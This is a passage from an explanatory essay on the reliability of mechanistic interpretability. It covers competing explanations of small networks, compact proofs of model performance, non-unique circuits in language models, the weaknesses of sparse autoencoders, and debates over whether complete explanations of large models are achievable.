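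In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and came to "completely different conclusions". They found that hidden units sort shuffles into families. For example, a unit might output zero whenever the combined shuffle moves the first card to last place. By combining enough outputs like this, the network can identify the right shuffle. Stander and colleagues write that it is incredibly difficult to be confident about an interpretation, even in such a simple and well-understood setting.

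Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. In many of the networks, the tables rearrange a small, fixed set of arrows, and this explains both the tables and the families.

Wu and colleagues also checked the evidence for the earlier explanation, which Stander and colleagues had tested by changing activations, with the results they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same changes in a network where that explanation could not be true, and the effects were in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

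### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a harder test. If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it usually gives the right answer.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention and then copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. For the numbers 10, 12, 11 and 5, for example, 12 gets about 73% of the attention, 11 gets 21%, 10 gets 6% and 5 gets almost none.

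Someone who knows nothing about the networks can get their exact accuracy by running all of the possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Knowing that the attention step takes a weighted average lets them check far fewer, because a network that is right for every sequence made from an input's largest number, its last number and one of the others must also be right for the full sequence. Knowing that small numbers get little attention lets them treat many of those numbers in groups, assuming the worst about each group.

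| What the proof checks | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of building such proofs. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network but guaranteed less, because the explanation didn't match the network exactly and the proof had to allow for the difference. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely.

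Allowing for the difference is hard because a proof has to cover the worst case. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which could move a score up or down by 0.01. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and together they typically change the score by about 0.1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, they rarely change the answer. But unless someone can show that the effects cancel, the proof has to allow for a total change of 1, so it fails. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when errors in several parts of the network combined, and they expect it to be a major obstacle for larger networks.

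A weak guarantee doesn't always mean the explanation is poor. When Gross and colleagues left out one mathematical trick, the guarantee in the last row fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, although they understood the networks just as well.

Wu and colleagues used the same method on 100 networks that combined shuffles. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing, and many of these departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. The explanation in terms of families guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues accept that this explanation still contains real observations and that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, all of which have a single hidden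 layer.

### 45,702 explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests can single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or, then searched it in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every subset of the network's units and connections and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a subset as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", without contradicting its activations. There were about 536 ways per subset on average, or 45,543 in total.
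- **Procedure first.** They wrote down two logical formulas for exclusive-or and looked for groups of units that behaved like the steps of each formula when someone changed their activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both formulas.

Most of these explanations contradict one another. Larger networks had more explanations, and the typical number found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had fewer units to spare.

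The textbook exclusive-or network can show where so many explanations come from. Suppose we split h₁ into two identical units, each with half of its outgoing weight. The network's outputs stay the same, and each unit's activation is still the number of inputs that are 1, which can be 0, 1 or 2. To label either unit as a logic gate, we have to choose a threshold. We can label it "at least one input is 1" if the threshold is between 0 and 1, or "both inputs are 1" if it is between 1 and 2.

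Each half can be labelled in two ways, so there are four ways to label the pair, and three of them pass the test. The fourth fails because it labels both halves "both inputs are 1", which can't distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1), and these need different outputs. The three passing explanations conflict, even though it is clear that each unit counts. A test that required an explanation to predict the activations themselves would reject all three and accept counting.

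*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar example for circuits. Two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right, because both are the same size. But if we set A to 0 while the input is 1, the network still outputs 1 because B is still 1, while the explanation with only A predicts 0. If we test each unit this way, only the explanation with both units predicts every output correctly.

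The number of surviving explanations is therefore better evidence of how weak the tests are than of whether a true explanation exists. Anyone can inspect the weights of such a small network, and two contradictory claims about its calculation can't both be right.

Some differences between explanations don't matter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that we can always get a new explanation by changing the coordinates or adding a variable that does nothing. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. They suggest that people who need an explanation only for prediction or control may not care whether it is unique.

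### Many circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every possible explanation of a language model, but they can search for explanations repeatedly and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees "A B C D" and must later complete "A B C". They varied how common the words were, repeated each search three times in five models and found 75 circuits.

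The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, so they looked like separate mechanisms. But circuits found with rare words generally worked for common words too, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the model did the same calculation each time. Where the model had spare routes, tiny differences affected which one the search kept.

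They also found that a common way of scoring circuits can overstate their accuracy. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection from a chosen part of the model, including connections the search had rejected. This made some circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were.

Different circuits do not always turn out to be the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices that an analyst could reasonably make and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. It also compared two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting its activation to zero and replacing it with an activation from another input, and their results for the same neurons disagreed completely.

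A mathematical argument suggests that larger models will have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little in common can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some very different ones must give nearly the same result.

### Splitting activations into features

Most large models mix many features in the same neurons, so researchers often try to separate the features before they look for circuits. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes a version that computes

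z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where x is the list of activations and b is a list of offsets. W_enc turns the activations into an amount for each candidate feature, and TopK keeps the k largest amounts and sets the others to zero. W_dec then rebuilds the activations from the amounts that are left. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it.

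An autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly and still identify the wrong features. In the pentagon example, the arrows for "French" and "horses" add up to a shorter arrow in the "date" direction. Suppose an autoencoder has learned all five directions correctly but keeps only one feature at a time. For a French text about horses, it represents the activations as 0.618 units of "date". This reconstructs them exactly, even though the text contains no date.

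Reconstructions of large models' activations aren't perfect. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

Researchers often report the share of the loss that a reconstruction recovers, which can make the damage look small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 10 when someone blanks out a layer, and is 2.8 when they use the reconstruction instead. The reconstruction recovers 7.2 of the 8 points, or 90%, but the typical probability the model gives to the right token still falls from 13.5% to about 6%.

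The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained the same autoencoder on the same data from different starting weights and found that only about 30% of the features matched. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can work well without producing reproducible features. With so little overlap between runs, it is hard to argue that the autoencoder has found the model's own set of features.

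### Good scores for random features

To check thousands of features, researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one and then test whether the description predicts which texts activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that scores from such tests don't distinguish a trained model from one with random weights.

A network with random weights can get good scores because the text itself has patterns. The network produces different activations for "dog" and "parliament", so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "dog". The description "mentions dogs" is accurate, but the network has learned nothing about dogs and does nothing useful with the word.

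*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the autoencoder's features instead. On three standard tests, the random features did almost as well as the trained ones:

| Test | Random features | Trained features |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting properties of the text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

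These results don't show that every feature is an illusion. When Lindsey and colleagues, using a related method, replaced features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A description that merely fitted the text could not have changed the answer in this way. But someone who knows only that a feature has a sensible name, or that an autoencoder scores well on average, knows very little about how the model works.

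### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, reported that they had not helped with the practical task of detecting prompts with harmful intent. A linear probe fitted directly to the model's activations did better than one that used the autoencoder's features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team said it would give autoencoders a lower priority.

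Other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites one study in which simple probes beat autoencoders even when data were scarce or badly labelled. In another, prompting a model to behave differently worked better than changing its features.

A probe can detect harmful intent without explaining how the model detects it, so these comparisons test usefulness more than understanding. They still count against autoencoders, because if the features were the ones the model uses, we would expect them to help most on unfamiliar prompts, where a probe could otherwise rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

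In December 2025 the team went further and gave up complete reverse engineering of models as its main goal. It now favours "pragmatic" work: choosing a problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on it and trying the simplest method first. Neel Nanda, who led the research on the clock network, leads this team. The change is strong evidence of what experienced researchers expect to achieve soon, but it doesn't prove that a complete explanation is impossible.

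### Is the search misguided?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the problem goes beyond one disappointing tool. They say years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves because researchers wrongly assume they will find mechanisms that people can follow. They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a society, and may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down instead, looking for large-scale patterns in a model's activations that correspond to things like honesty, without first explaining the individual parts.

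They cite DeepMind's decision as evidence. The newsletter version of their essay says that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, while the version on the AI Frontiers website says, more accurately, that DeepMind's researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders.

The essay was partly a response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written a month earlier that researchers might develop an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also argued that interpretability could help scientists learn from models that predict protein structures but give people no biological insight. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the assumption that Hendrycks and Hiscott reject.

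Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that nobody will follow everything a large model does, as Lillicrap and Kording also suspected. But "failed to provide insight" is too strong. Nobody knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes until Lindsey and colleagues examined its internal computation, and the model described its method incorrectly when asked.

The top-down approach is also closer to mechanistic interpretability than the essay's title suggests. Someone who finds a pattern of activations for honesty still has to show that the model uses it, usually by changing the pattern and checking what the model does, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "spider" and "ant". Like a feature, the pattern might also appear in a random network, or work on familiar prompts and fail on new ones.

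### How to measure coverage

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by measuring three things about the same explanation: how much of the model's behaviour it recovers, how long it is, and how well it predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs and under interventions. An explanation can easily do well on one of these measures alone. A full copy of the model recovers all of its behaviour but is no shorter than the model. "It usually picks common words" is short but recovers little. A list of the model's past answers recovers everything on the old prompts but fails on new ones.

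A fair test would start with a random sample of prompts, chosen before anyone knew which ones the method could handle. One group would write an explanation, and a second group would use it to predict the model's answers to new prompts and the effects of changing its activations. The second group would also try random features and rival explanations. If a rival explanation did equally well, they would look for an intervention for which the two explanations predicted different results. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this test would replace the researchers' own judgement of which graphs were satisfying.

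*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But nobody can run a language model on every possible prompt, so for now researchers must rely on samples for most questions about large models.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an idea of how large those samples would need to be. It examined 30 small networks that could tell with 100% accuracy whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. Ten of the networks needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. To test whether a set of units is large enough, a researcher swaps in the units' activations from another input and counts how often the network's answer changes as expected. The number of swaps needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the set's success rate and the passing threshold.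 If a set must succeed more than 90% of the time to pass, one that succeeds 91% of the time takes about 100 times as many swaps to confirm as one that always succeeds.
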